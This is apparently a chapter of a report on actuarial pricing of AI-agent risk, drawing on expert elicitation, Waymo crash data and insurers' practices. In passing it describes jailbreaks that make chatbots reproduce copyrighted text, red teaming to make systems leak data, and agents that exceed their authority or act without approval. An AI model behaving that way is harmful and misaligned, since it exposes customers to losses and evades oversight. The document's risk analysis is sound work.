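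One argument against using cyber insurance as the reference class, which Zhu also makes, is that most cyber policies pay after a security breach or something like it, while an agent can cause a loss with no attacker involved. How often hackers break into companies is a poor guide to how often an agent pays the wrong supplier because it misread a contract. Claims against accountants or software contractors might be a better guide to that kind of mistake, though an agent may repeat a mistake a thousand times in a morning, much faster than a person could.

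Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, argue that even "AI agents" is too broad a class. The same model can be harmless in a test environment, costly when it moves a company's live data, and catastrophic in a regulated financial workflow. They would pool only agents that work in the same defined role, with limited permissions and comparable logs. This is a sound objection to a single rate for all agents, but it leaves the insurer with almost no data for the narrower class. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that AI agents have no histories of closed claims yet, and they tested their own method partly on a simulated portfolio.

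Narrow classes are more relevant than broad ones but have less data. Credibility weighting uses the broad class as the prior and gives the narrow class more weight as its data accumulate. The choice of broad class eventually stops mattering much, but in the first few years it can still change the estimate severalfold, as the last row of the table shows. An insurer unsure which of two classes to use should calculate the rate with both and check whether the difference affects its decision.

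### Near misses and event trees

An industry with few accidents may have many near misses. If investigators know that there is about one accident for every 200 near misses, 400 near misses a year imply about two accidents. Airlines and pilots have long reported near misses to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which is separate from the regulator. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop of 22 experts at which participants cited this system as a model for AI. Jackson and colleagues write that, for now, near misses for catastrophic AI risks are poorly documented. The ratio of near misses to accidents is also unknown for a new technology, and borrowing it from an older one brings back the problem of choosing a comparison class.

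An event tree can be used to estimate how often an accident will happen even if none has happened yet. It starts with an initiating event and multiplies that event's frequency by the probability of each later step towards the accident. A fault tree works backwards from the accident to the combinations of faults that could cause it. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large-scale use of both methods, when commercial nuclear power had too short a history for anyone to estimate the rate of meltdowns from past ones.

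In an invented example, a firm receives 20 fraudulent invoices a year. Its filter misses 1 in 10 of them, its AI agent approves 1 in 20 of those the filter misses, and the bank fails to stop half of the payments:

> 20 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.05 losses a year

That is one loss every 20 years, provided that 1 in 20 is the agent's approval rate for fraudulent invoices that got past the filter. An invoice that fools the filter is probably more likely than average to fool the agent too. If the agent approves 1 in 4 of these, the firm should expect a loss every four years. Testing the agent on a random sample of fraudulent invoices would have missed this.

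Most current AI risk models assume that the steps are independent, which Jackson and colleagues consider a general weakness. For instance, a model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Accounting for every pair of steps soon becomes impractical, because five steps have 10 pairs and ten have 45. Like a test, a tree also leaves out whatever its builders didn't foresee, so the total over all the trees is better read as a lower bound.

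### Asking experts for the missing numbers

When nobody has measured a step in the tree, the remaining option is to ask experts in the field. Structured methods such as Delphi collect each expert's estimate separately, show the experts one another's reasons, and then collect revised estimates. This can take a huge amount of work. According to *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026), a US study of five nuclear plants, published in 1990, drew on several hundred experts over several years.

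The research organisation SaferAI has used such methods to turn AI test scores into probabilities of a successful cyberattack. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes the initial pilot. The researchers took five tasks of increasing difficulty from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking puzzles that records how long the fastest human team needed for each. For each task, they asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group would be to create working malware for use against a large company if it had a model that could solve that task but nothing harder. They told the experts to assume a 25% chance without AI.

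The researchers invited 20 people to a two-hour online workshop, and seven gave estimates for all five tasks. The researchers excluded the responses of two who had misinterpreted the question. The experts worked in two groups that did not talk to each other. The table shows the range of published final answers in each group.

| Hardest task the model can solve | Fastest human team | Group A | Group B |
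|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28–29% | 25.5–30% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 35–45% | 27–28% |
| Unbreakable | 2 hours 3 minutes | 32–45% | 30% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 4 hours 4 minutes | 55–60% | 33% |
| Frog WAF | 5 hours 30 minutes | 70–75% | 38% |

Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited skills, so a model that could solve the hardest puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought that solving puzzles shows little, because puzzles are tidy and real malware development is messy. The average for the hardest task is 58%, which matches no published answer and which neither argument supports. A decision-maker would learn more from seeing 38% and 72% reported separately, with the reason for the gap. They would also see that the next thing to measure is how much a model helps people with real attacks. The close agreement within each group is weak evidence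 of accuracy, since its members had just heard each other's arguments.

The full study, Murray, Quarks and colleagues' *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), covers nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model multiplies four factors:

> expected annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per successful attack

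The chance of success is itself the product of the probabilities of each step in an attack, as in an event tree. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The researchers first estimated each factor assuming that AI gives attackers no real help. They then asked how it would change if attackers had a model that could solve a given task from Cybench or BountyBench, a benchmark built on real software vulnerabilities.

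Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached took part. They worked on only one of the nine models, which covered a ransomware attack on a small company. For each factor and each task, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. Each expert gave about 50 of these sets of numbers in each of two rounds. Between rounds, the experts discussed their disagreements in a workshop led by people with a strong record in forecasting.

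The experts' answers differed much more for open-ended quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities, which can't exceed 100%. Disagreement about the open-ended quantities also grew as the tasks got harder. One expert gave a number that was a third of the baseline without AI, and another gave the same answer for every task. The experts' stated ranges are a poor guide to who is likely to be wrong, because the correlation between an expert's distance from the group's average and their stated uncertainty varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts.

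For the other eight models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played five experts with different backgrounds. On the ransomware model, where its estimates could be compared with those of human experts, its probabilities were within 6% of theirs on average. Its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and in some comparisons the human estimates implied an increase in total risk more than ten times as large. In two of the other models, the simulated experts' estimates implied that AI lowers the expected loss. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts giving narrower ranges than the baseline, which cuts off the rare, very large losses and so lowers the average. They rightly advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

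Lorenz and Fritz repeated both SaferAI exercises with panels made up only of AI models. They traced one persistent gap between the panels and the human experts to an ambiguous question, and the gap closed when they reworded the question. Their panels also predicted the scores of AI agents on three hacking benchmarks to within about 5 percentage points on average. Those predictions could be checked against actual scores, and the panels could see the scores of similar agents. Estimating the chance that a criminal group succeeds is a different skill, and nobody knows the true chance. The same problem affects expert panels of any size, including the 272 people whom *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked about the severity of AI harms over the next five years. Jackson and colleagues point out that modellers can check a flood model against flood records but have no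 outcomes to check against for catastrophic AI risks.

### Driverless cars, where someone counts the miles

Driverless cars have what most AI products lack: a natural unit of exposure, outcomes that police and insurers record, and a long human history to compare with. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of RAND, a US research organisation, calculated in *Driving to Safety* how far such cars would have to travel to prove themselves. American drivers then caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse would take

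> 3 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. Estimating their death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths, because the relative error is 1.96/√96, or 20%. At the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years for the first figure and 400 for the second.

The calculation was correct, but the fleets have since grown. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that Waymo has about 4,000 cars and that its latest safety data cover 50 million more miles than the release three months earlier. Researchers also turned to outcomes that are more common than deaths and so can be measured over far fewer miles.

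Insurance claims are one of these outcomes. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles in four cities with claims against human drivers, adjusted by postcode. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives the results shown in the first two rows below. The third row comes from a study of crashes from 2021 to 2024 by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers. The last row comes from Waymo, whose newest figures run to the end of June 2026.

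| Data | Driverless miles | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo and Swiss Re, claims | 25.3 million | All drivers | 88% fewer for property damage, 92% fewer for injury |
| The same claims | 25.3 million | Drivers of the newest cars | 86% and 90% fewer |
| IIHS, crashes | About 50 million | Human drivers in the same cities | 68% fewer that police would record, 81% fewer with injuries |
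| Waymo, crashes | Over 270 million | Average human rate in the same areas | 82% fewer with injuries, 95% fewer with serious injuries |

The percentages measure different things. Liability claims depend partly on who was at fault, while Waymo counts every crash. Even so, all three sources point to a large reduction.

The IIHS result matters most for the question of independence, but making a fair comparison took considerable work. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* explains that human drivers leave about half of their crashes unreported to the police, while companies had to report even a car scraping its underside as it entered a car park. The researchers judged that only 22% of 736 reports about automated cars from several companies described a crash that police would have recorded if a human had been driving. Of those, 64 involved Waymo cars without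 a human driver. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. With only 64 crashes, the reduction could be anywhere from about 60% to 76% because of chance alone, and mistakes in sorting the reports could widen that range.

Waymo's rate was lower than the human rate by 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but on few miles. The Austin figure is too uncertain to take at face value, but Austin may also differ from the other cities, so credibility weighting suits this case. It uses the other cities as a prior for Austin and gives Austin's own record more weight as the miles there add up.

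### Objections to the crash data

The most common objection is that the human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, some of them in old cars with poor brakes. Critics cited by Infobae say the comparison mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. The claims study partly addresses this, because limiting the comparison group to drivers of the newest cars, which have such aids, changed the result by only 2 percentage points. But it doesn't separate out sober, attentive drivers. If they had half the average rate of injury crashes, Waymo's 82% reduction would shrink to 64%. The right comparison depends on the decision. Someone estimating how a city's injuries would change needs to know which drivers the robotaxis would replace, while a careful driver deciding whether to take one needs the rate for careful drivers.

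A second dispute is about who holds the data. Only Waymo gave the IIHS its mileage, so the researchers could not calculate a reliable rate for Cruise, Zoox or anyone else, and even the independent study relies on Waymo's own count of miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) works around missing mileage by comparing the mix of crash types for driverless cars and human drivers. If collisions at junctions make up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars, then those cars compare better with human drivers at junctions than they do overall. But this method can't show whether they crash less overall. Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, raised a different objection, telling reporters that dashboards of totals can serve as publicity and play down rare situations, traffic jams and minor incidents.

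The record also covers a limited kind of driving. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars keep to city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, and Waymo uses human crash rates for surface streets, which exclude motorways. According to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, the company paused its motorway service in several cities in May 2026 to improve how its cars handle construction sites. The crash rate on mapped streets does not show how often the cars would crash at construction sites on motorways.

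Deaths and serious injuries are still too rare to give a precise rate. For the 220 million miles to March 2026, Waymo reports 47 fewer crashes with serious injuries than expected, a 94% reduction, which implies about 50 expected crashes and 3 actual ones. With only 3 crashes, the true reduction could be anything from about 82% to 99%, even if the human benchmark is exactly right. Waymo has now driven roughly RAND's 275 million miles, but that figure assumes no deaths. At least one person has died in a crash involving a Waymo car. A motorcyclist ran into the back of the car and was then hit by another vehicle. Counting that death, regardless of fault, raises the distance needed for the same proof to about 435 million miles.

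These figures also allow a check on the near-miss method. If serious crashes had fallen only as much as injury crashes in general, by 82%, there would have been about 9 instead of 3. If 9 were the true expected number, a count of 3 or fewer would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. So an analyst who applied the human ratio of minor to serious crashes would probably have overestimated Waymo's serious crashes threefold. For a new kind of AI agent, nobody knows whether the same method would overestimate or underestimate serious harm.

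### Why old data lose value

The gamma-Poisson formula gives a claim from three years ago the same weight as one from last week. That is reasonable for house fires but less so for an AI product, which may get a new model, new safeguards and new permissions every few months, and whose users keep finding new uses for it. Attackers also change their methods. Murray and colleagues cite the criminal group Cl0p, which used to both encrypt and steal its victims' files but now increasingly just steals them. They warn that cyberattack data more than a year old may not reflect the current situation, though they often had to use older data because nothing else was available.

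A simple remedy is to count old evidence at a discount. If w is a weight between 0 and 1, the formula becomes

> estimated rate = (a + w × old claims + new claims) / (b + w × old firm-years + new firm-years)

Suppose the prior is again 2 claims in 1,000 firm-years, and there were 4 claims in 500 firm-years last year, with the previous model, and 1 in 500 this year. Counting last year in full gives an estimated rate of 3.5 claims per 1,000 firm-years, counting it at a quarter weight gives 2.5, and ignoring it gives 2.0.

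An insurer can also discount data steadily as they age. With a half-life of six months, data count for half after six months and a quarter after a year. However long the insurer collects data at a constant pace, its whole history then counts for no more than about nine months of fresh data. An insurer with 500 firm-years of exposure a year and a prior equivalent to 1,000 firm-years would therefore never give its own records more than about 27% of the weight in its estimate. Without the discount, that share would pass 80% within ten years. So if AI products keep changing fast enough to justify this discount, the choice of comparison class may stay important for as long as the product exists.

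The formula doesn't determine w. An analyst can try several values and keep the one that would have best predicted the following year's claims, but with one or two claims a year, this test has almost no statistical power. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop generally thought that events such as the release of a much more capable model or the discovery of a new method of attack should prompt an update, not just a fixed calendar. This makes sense for AI, where the risk may barely change for months and then change suddenly.

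Discounting all old data equally also wastes information, because some parts of the estimate go out of date faster than others. A new model changes the failure rate at once, but it may hardly affect the chance that a pharmacist catches a wrong answer, or what an injury costs. If a replay of old conversations shows that the new model fails half as often, an insurer can halve the old claim rate and keep the rest of its history, provided that the failures that lead to claims fell as much as the others. SaferAI's risk models similarly tie each factor to a test score, so that a better model changes the estimate without a new survey. This stops working once models solve every task on the test, because the score can no longer rise when a better model arrives.

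Frequent harms are easier than rare ones to measure before a product changes. Waymo's cars have recently driven about 50 million miles a quarter. At that pace, their record implies roughly 34 injury crashes per quarter and fewer than one with serious injuries. If a software update doubled both rates, the increase in injury crashes would probably be detectable within three months. Detecting the increase in serious-injury crashes could easily take more than a year, and by then the cars would be running different software.

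## Pricing AI risk: why insurers need usage data

An insurer has to set a price before it knows what the year's claims will be. It starts from the expected loss and adds loadings:

> premium = (claims per unit of exposure × units of exposure × average claim) + loadings for uncertainty, capital and expenses

The uncertainty loading protects the insurer in case its estimate of the claim rate is too low. The capital loading pays investors for the money the insurer must hold in reserve for bad years. Expenses include salaries, brokers' commission and the cost of inspecting customers' systems.

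In this invented case, an AI agent makes one costly error per 200,000 actions, and each one leads to a $15,000 claim. One firm's agent takes 50,000 actions a year and another's takes 20 million. The insurer adds 30% of the expected loss for uncertainty and 10% for capital, and it spends 30% of the premium on expenses.

| Invented figures, per year | Light user | Heavy user |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 50,000 | 20,000,000 |
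| Expected claims | 0.25 | 100 |
| Expected loss | $3,750 | $1,500,000 |
| Uncertainty loading | $1,125 | $450,000 |
| Capital loading | $375 | $150,000 |
| Expenses | $2,250 | $900,000 |
| Premium | $7,500 | $3,000,000 |

Fixed costs would make the light user's policy more expensive than this. For example, *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (Risk & Insurance, 2026) reports that running one set of benchmarks on Claude Opus 4.6 cost just under $5,000, which is more than the light user's expected loss.

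The light user has a 78% chance of making no claim in a year, so the insurer can learn almost nothing from that user's own record about how often its agent fails. The heavy user would make roughly 80 to 120 claims, enough to estimate the agent's error rate to within about 20%. A group of 400 light users would provide as much evidence as the heavy user, but only if the insurer knows how many actions their agents took. Without that count, the insurer can't calculate the claim rate it needs for credibility weighting.

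### What revenue and headcount miss

Insurers usually estimate exposure from a company's size or revenue. Suppose both firms have 200 employees and $50 million in revenue. An insurer that sees only these figures has to charge them the same price. Their average expected loss is $751,875, so even before loadings the light user would pay 200 times its own expected loss, and the heavy user about half of its own. Headcount can even fall as exposure rises, since a firm that replaces clerks with agents has fewer employees and more agent actions.

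The light user would not buy at that price. Insurers call it adverse selection when a price that ignores differences in risk attracts the customers who cost the most. The table shows five firms that use the same agent, each willing to pay up to twice its expected loss. Each year, the insurer charges every firm the average expected loss of the firms it still covers, without loadings.

| Actions a year | Expected loss | Most the firm will pay | Year 1: $378,750 | Year 2: $900,000 | Year 3: $1,500,000 |
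|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | $3,750 | $7,500 | Refuses | – | – |
| 200,000 | $15,000 | $30,000 | Refuses | – | – |
| 1 million | $75,000 | $150,000 | Refuses | – | – |
| 4 million | $300,000 | $600,000 | Buys | Refuses | – |
| 20 million | $1,500,000 | $3,000,000 | Buys | Buys | Buys |

In the first year, the insurer collects $757,500 and should expect $1.8 million in claims. Raising the price drives out the next firm, and by the third year only the heaviest user remains. Charging 7.5 cents per action would make each firm's premium equal to its expected loss and keep all five firms.

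Real markets may unravel more slowly, because some firms misjudge their own risk and others have to buy cover to satisfy a client. But firms know roughly how much they use an agent, since they pay for it. An insurer that asks only about revenue therefore knows less than its customers about usage, the most important number.

### Replacing the missing claims data

In their July 2026 report, Trout and colleagues propose pricing the risk of AI agents as severity × probability × usage, adjusted for safeguards, the customer's industry and losses that could hit many customers at once. The lead author's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), certifies AI agents and arranges insurance for them. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) notes that some people in the industry consider the report's warnings overblown and part of a campaign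 to sell new policies. This commercial interest is a good reason to be wary of the report's claims about the size of the danger and the need for insurance, but the pricing method doesn't depend on those claims.

To estimate severity, Trout and colleagues would start with insurers' private records, because public incident databases rarely include costs. They would also use data on losses that didn't involve AI. For example, a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted text creates much the same legal risk as an employee who does so. To find out how large the worst losses could be, they suggest red teaming, in which testers attack a system to identify, for example, the most sensitive data they can make it leak.

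Probability is harder to estimate, since insurers have few claims from AI agents. Trout and colleagues propose using failure rates from tests that simulate the agent's normal work as a temporary substitute for claims data. These tests measure the current version of the customer's own system, whereas industry-wide claims reflect last year's versions and average over systems with very different safeguards. Insurers would then give discounts for stronger safeguards. Nuclear insurers have long varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports, and cyber insurers offer discounts of up to 25% for good security.

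They base their approach to measuring usage on telematics, in which a device in a car sends the insurer data on how the customer drives. AI model providers and cloud computing companies already hold similar records for AI agents.

| What a provider could report | What it would help an insurer estimate |
|---|---|
| Number of model calls and tool actions | Overall exposure |
| Number of payments, code executions and changes to outside systems | Exposure to costly errors |
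| Model version | Whether old test results still apply |
| Whether content filters are on, and how often the provider blocks requests | Failure rate |
| Whether the agent stops for human approval when it should | Chance that a failure causes a loss |
| Summaries of what the agent's outputs are about | Whether the agent has moved into riskier work, such as from customer support to financial advice |

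Trout and colleagues expect insurers to begin with frequent audits, perhaps rerunning tests every quarter, and to arrange data-sharing with providers later. Audits cost more per customer than data-sharing, so small firms would benefit most once it is in place. But providers' data would not cover a firm that runs an open-weight model on its own computers. That firm would have to count its agent's actions itself, and the insurer would need a way to check the count.

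### Pricing from the record of what an agent did

A simple count treats reading a file and deleting a database as equal exposure. Xu and colleagues try to fix this with a four-step method that uses traces, the logs of the tool calls an agent makes during a task.

1. Sort each action into a class, such as reading, writing, paying or deleting.
2. Score the action by how hard it is to undo, how much it could affect, how uncertain it is, how late in the task it comes and how clearly an investigator could attribute a loss to it. The first score multiplies the rest, so an action that changes nothing scores zero.
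3. Combine the scores into one for the whole task, giving extra weight to the riskiest actions.
4. Use that score, the type of task and the value of the customer's assets to estimate the chance and size of a loss, then apply the terms of the policy.

The last step uses this formula:

> expected claim = chance of a loss × attribution score × (1 − share the customer bears) × average insured part of the loss

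The policy covers the part of a loss above the deductible, up to its limit. Suppose a task has a 1% chance of causing a $50,000 loss, the attribution score is 0.8, the customer bears 10%, the deductible is $10,000 and the limit is $100,000. The expected claim is 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.9 × $40,000 = $288.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on 25,000 simulated tasks from four types of customer. A flat price per task for all customers was wrong by $17,700 on average, while the trace-based price was wrong by $569. Under the flat price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, and some financial firms underpaid by as much as $55,000. When customers could leave, the low-risk customers left, as in the example of the five firms.

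These results depend on assumed losses. Xu and colleagues had no settled claims, so they wrote rules that assign a loss to each task, with dollar amounts guided by 31 public cases. A price that uses the same rules was bound to come close to those losses. The simulation shows that a flat price does badly if losses vary this much between customers and tasks, but it can't show whether real losses vary this much. Experts reviewed 300 traces and accepted 295 of the assigned labels unchanged. That suggests the rules are sensible, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't confirm the dollar amounts, and they don't offer their figures as insurance rates.

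The evidence from real agent behaviour is more modest. On 5,000 recorded coding sessions, the risk score would rate a failed session as riskier than a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network trained on the raw sequences of tool calls reached 68%. Xu and colleagues prefer their own score because a customer or claims adjuster can see why a task received it. Giving up some accuracy for that is reasonable in a contract that people may dispute.

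Traces can also show when a person should check an action before the agent takes it. On 1,000 real coding traces, with losses calculated by the same rules, sending 18.8% of tasks for review cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. A panel of AI models had to send 51.3% for review to achieve the same reduction. Accurate pricing alone did not reduce these losses, because insurance only moves them from the customer to the insurer.

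Accurate pricing did not keep the simulated insurer solvent either. Premiums that covered average losses usually fell short of a period's claims and administrative costs. Adding a heavy loading to premiums for the worst 5% of losses raised the solvency rate from 4.5% to 79.8%, but fewer customers bought the policy. This supports charging a capital loading, even for an insurer with excellent usage data.

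### From a benchmark score to a copyright bill

Outsiders can attempt a similar calculation with public data. Yu and colleagues estimated how much a platform with 1,000 daily users would owe each year because its chatbot reproduced copyrighted text after a jailbreak.

| Factor | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Queries per year | 3.65 million | Assumed: 1,000 users with ten queries a day each |
| Share that are jailbreaks for copyrighted text | 1% | Substitute: jailbreaks of any kind in WildChat |
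| Chance that the jailbreak works | 0.6%, rounded to 1% | Measured: GPT-4 Turbo on HarmBench, a safety benchmark |
| Chance that a success leads to a lawsuit or payment | 0.2%, rounded to 0.1% | Substitute: 3,944 new US copyright lawsuits a year, divided by about 2 million takedown notices |
| Loss per case | $31,591 | Measured: typical award in 202 US cases |

Rounding each factor to a power of ten gives about $10,000 a year, close to the roughly $13,000 that the unrounded values give. The substitutes and the choice of average affect the estimate far more. If awards are log-normal, using the mean award instead of the typical one would alone raise the estimate from $10,000 to about $130,000.

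The chance of a lawsuit is the weakest factor in the calculation. Every successful jailbreak is treated as if it had prompted a takedown notice, even though notices mostly concern material that anyone can find online, and a copyright owner will rarely learn what a chatbot wrote to one user in private. The unrounded figures imply about 0.4 lawsuits a year for 1,000 daily users. At that rate, a platform with 10 million daily users would face about 4,100 a year, more than all the copyright lawsuits now filed each year in US federal courts. The calculation therefore almost certainly predicts far too many lawsuits, though it also underestimates the cost of each one.

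Yu and colleagues offer the calculation as an illustration and encourage others to substitute better values. An insurer with access to the platform's records could replace the first two factors with counts, and could eventually take the last two from its own claims. It would still need a separate estimate for copyright claims about training data, which the calculation leaves out. The Royal Gazette reports that Anthropic must pay $1.5 billion to writers who accused it of training models on their work.

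### Whether a test score can support a price

Gallagher Re, a broker that arranges insurance for insurers, argued in June 2026 that current AI tests were not designed for underwriting. Benchmarks of ability do not measure what Ed Pocock, the firm's head of cyber security, says insurers care about: "how models fail, how often they fail" and whether many customers' systems could fail together (Rosanes, 2026, *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*).

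Risk & Insurance describes two further problems with benchmarks. Developers increasingly train models on benchmark material, which inflates the scores. Many models also score close to the maximum, so insurers can't use the scores to tell careful customers from careless ones. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro gets about 95% on a benchmark of advanced science questions, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet gets about 98% on a programming benchmark.

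This criticism is right about benchmarks of ability but applies less to tests of a customer's own agent in the environment where it runs. Gallagher Re wants tests that include realistic inputs and deliberate attacks and are repeated as models change (Mixides, 2026, *Gallagher Re calls for improved AI model assessment methods*). Trout and colleagues ask for much the same.

Even a good test may be too small to set a price. AIUC's certification puts an agent through about 5,000 simulations. Suppose an agent passed all of them, and each counted as one independent action. By the 3/n rule, its error rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,667, which is 120 times the rate in the invented case. The light user's expected loss could then be up to $450,000, instead of $3,750. AIUC's simulations are deliberately difficult, so errors in ordinary work should be rarer than this limit suggests, but the test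 doesn't show how much rarer. A test of this size can identify agents too unreliable to insure, but an insurer needs claims from millions of counted actions to tell a good agent from a very good one.

Gallagher Re's other objection is to pricing models that outsiders can't test. Anthropic initially gave its Mythos model only to vetted partners because the model could find and exploit software flaws. Pocock told reporters that a model "cannot be meaningfully priced" without independent evaluation, and that insurers might charge for their uncertainty instead. If the insurer in the invented case raised its uncertainty loading from 30% to 150% of the expected loss, the light user's premium would rise from $7,500 to about $13,900. But "cannot" is too strong, because an insurer with enough claims and usage data can price a system it has never tested, although it won't have those data when a model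 is new.

### What cyber insurance shows

No public study has shown that firms whose AI agents do better on tests make fewer insurance claims. Cyber insurers faced the same question about outside scans of a company's computer systems and now have some evidence. Reinsurance News describes a Gallagher Re analysis of more than 47,000 companies and over 1,000 claims. Companies in the riskiest fifth by security score were more than twice as likely to make a claim as those in the safest fifth, and more than three times as likely to make a ransomware claim.

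Part of that difference may reflect company size. Gallagher Re's *Scanning the Horizon* (2024) warns that many of the cyber risk factors it examined correlate strongly with each other and with revenue, since a large company has more computers to attack and more staff to deceive. In an earlier model by Gallagher (2022), Gallagher Re's parent company, revenue was the strongest predictor of claims. But a scan can measure exposure better than revenue does. Insurance Business' *Leaked data found to be key signal in cyber claims analysis* reports that the number of internet addresses a company has visible from outside can track claims more closely than revenue or headcount. In September 2026, Pocock, Poynter and Dyson found that measures of a company's digital footprint improved predictions that already used revenue, industry and country.

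The closest equivalent for an AI agent is a count of its actions. The cyber studies therefore support usage-based pricing at least as strongly as they support pricing from test scores. The companies that supplied the scans have an interest in selling them, but the studies measured outcomes by actual claims, which no one can yet do for AI.

A similar study of AI agents would need many customers. In the analysis of 47,000 companies, about 2% made a claim. At that rate, an AI insurer with 1,000 customers would see about 20 claims. If the riskiest fifth of customers were twice as likely to claim as the safest fifth, the riskiest might make six claims and the safest three, a difference that chance could easily produce. Insurers could get an answer much sooner by pooling their data, as Trout and colleagues recommend.

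Trout and colleagues also use cyber insurance to argue that good underwriting and help with security reduce losses. They compare loss ratios, meaning claims as a share of premiums, among the 20 largest cyber insurance groups in US regulatory data. The gap between the best and worst quarter of these groups grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, as ransomware attacks surged. But luck alone would create some gap between groups sorted by loss ratio, and each quarter contains only five groups. They also cite a survey of German businesses in which cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years among insured firms and 250% across the economy. This evidence is more direct, although firms that buy insurance may be more careful anyway.

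### Who runs the tests and who sees the records

Fortune (2025) reports that AIUC offers standards, audits and liability cover together. Klaimee, a start-up, sells a similar package. AIUC's co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune that independent bodies should test AI agents, as they do cars in official crash tests. AIUC is independent of the companies that build the agents, but it benefits when an agent passes, because certification leads to an insurance sale.

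The conflict is more serious when the company doing the testing doesn't pay the claims. An insurer that pays them itself has a strong reason to test strictly. A company that earns fees for certificates while other insurers carry the risk has less reason, though it would lose their trust if certified agents kept causing losses. Proeve, in *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, proposes an independent rater between insurer and customer, like a credit rating agency between lender and borrower. That would separate testing from insurance, but the rater could still favour whoever paid it. Funding from the whole industry would weaken that incentive. Trout and colleagues cite Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to address electrical hazards.

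Sharing usage data can also expose customers' personal details, trade secrets and the instructions a firm has written for its agent, all of which can appear in traces. But an insurer can do much of its pricing without seeing the traces. The formula requires the number of payments an agent made, but not the names of the people it paid. A provider could therefore report monthly counts by type of action without sharing the text of the traces.

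Claims are harder to handle this way. To decide whether a policy covers a loss, an adjuster may need the full log of what the agent did. Trout and colleagues want the logs partly so that adjusters can compare what a customer did with what it had promised to do. A customer might reasonably worry that the insurer will search them for a reason not to pay. Letting the insurer see only the logs of the disputed task would reduce that risk, but would not help if the dispute were about the customer's general precautions.

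### What insurers ask for and sell

Most insurance against AI losses still comes from policies that don't mention AI. According to PYMNTS, Trout and colleagues report that more than 90% of insurers' AI exposure is in such "silent" cover. Insurers have started to exclude AI from some of these policies, while other insurers sell cover that names it.

Freddie Scarratt, an executive at Gallagher Re, told an audience that included The Royal Gazette that these insurers can either estimate the frequency and severity of losses from lawsuits or connect to customers' AI systems and stress-test them. Armilla, a specialist insurer, takes the second approach. Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026) reports that Armilla tests models for weaknesses before offering cover and checks whether the customer's risk management meets international standards. It declines anything related to medical diagnosis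 or mental health. Munich Re insures companies that develop AI models and companies that use them.

AIUC's approach also starts with tests. AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026) announced in February that ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, had passed AIUC's certification and obtained a policy from other insurers. The policy covers mistakes such as giving a customer wrong information. AIUC says its test simulations, modelled on documented AI failures, give insurers the risk profile they need. TecnoAndroid's *AIUC-1* says that AI systems run and analyse the tests, while people make the final checks. AIUC has raised about €47 million, so investors at least expect demand for this kind of testing.

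The cyber insurer Cowbell has added AI coverage to more conventional products. In April it launched a policy that covers AI incidents, with limits of up to $10 million, for US companies with revenues between $250 million and $1 billion (Cowbell, 2026). Revenue determines who can buy the policy, though not necessarily its price, but a company in that range could have an agent that takes 50,000 actions a year or one that takes 20 million.

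Cowbell has also announced a separate AI liability policy for small and medium-sized US businesses, which goes on sale on 1 January 2027. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* explains that the policy covers agents that exceed their authority, act without required approval, expose data or produce inaccurate or unsafe outputs. It can pay for misdirected transactions, runaway usage charges and "LLMjacking", in which someone steals access to a company's paid AI model. It can also cover claims from other people for discrimination, copyright infringement, injury or property damage.

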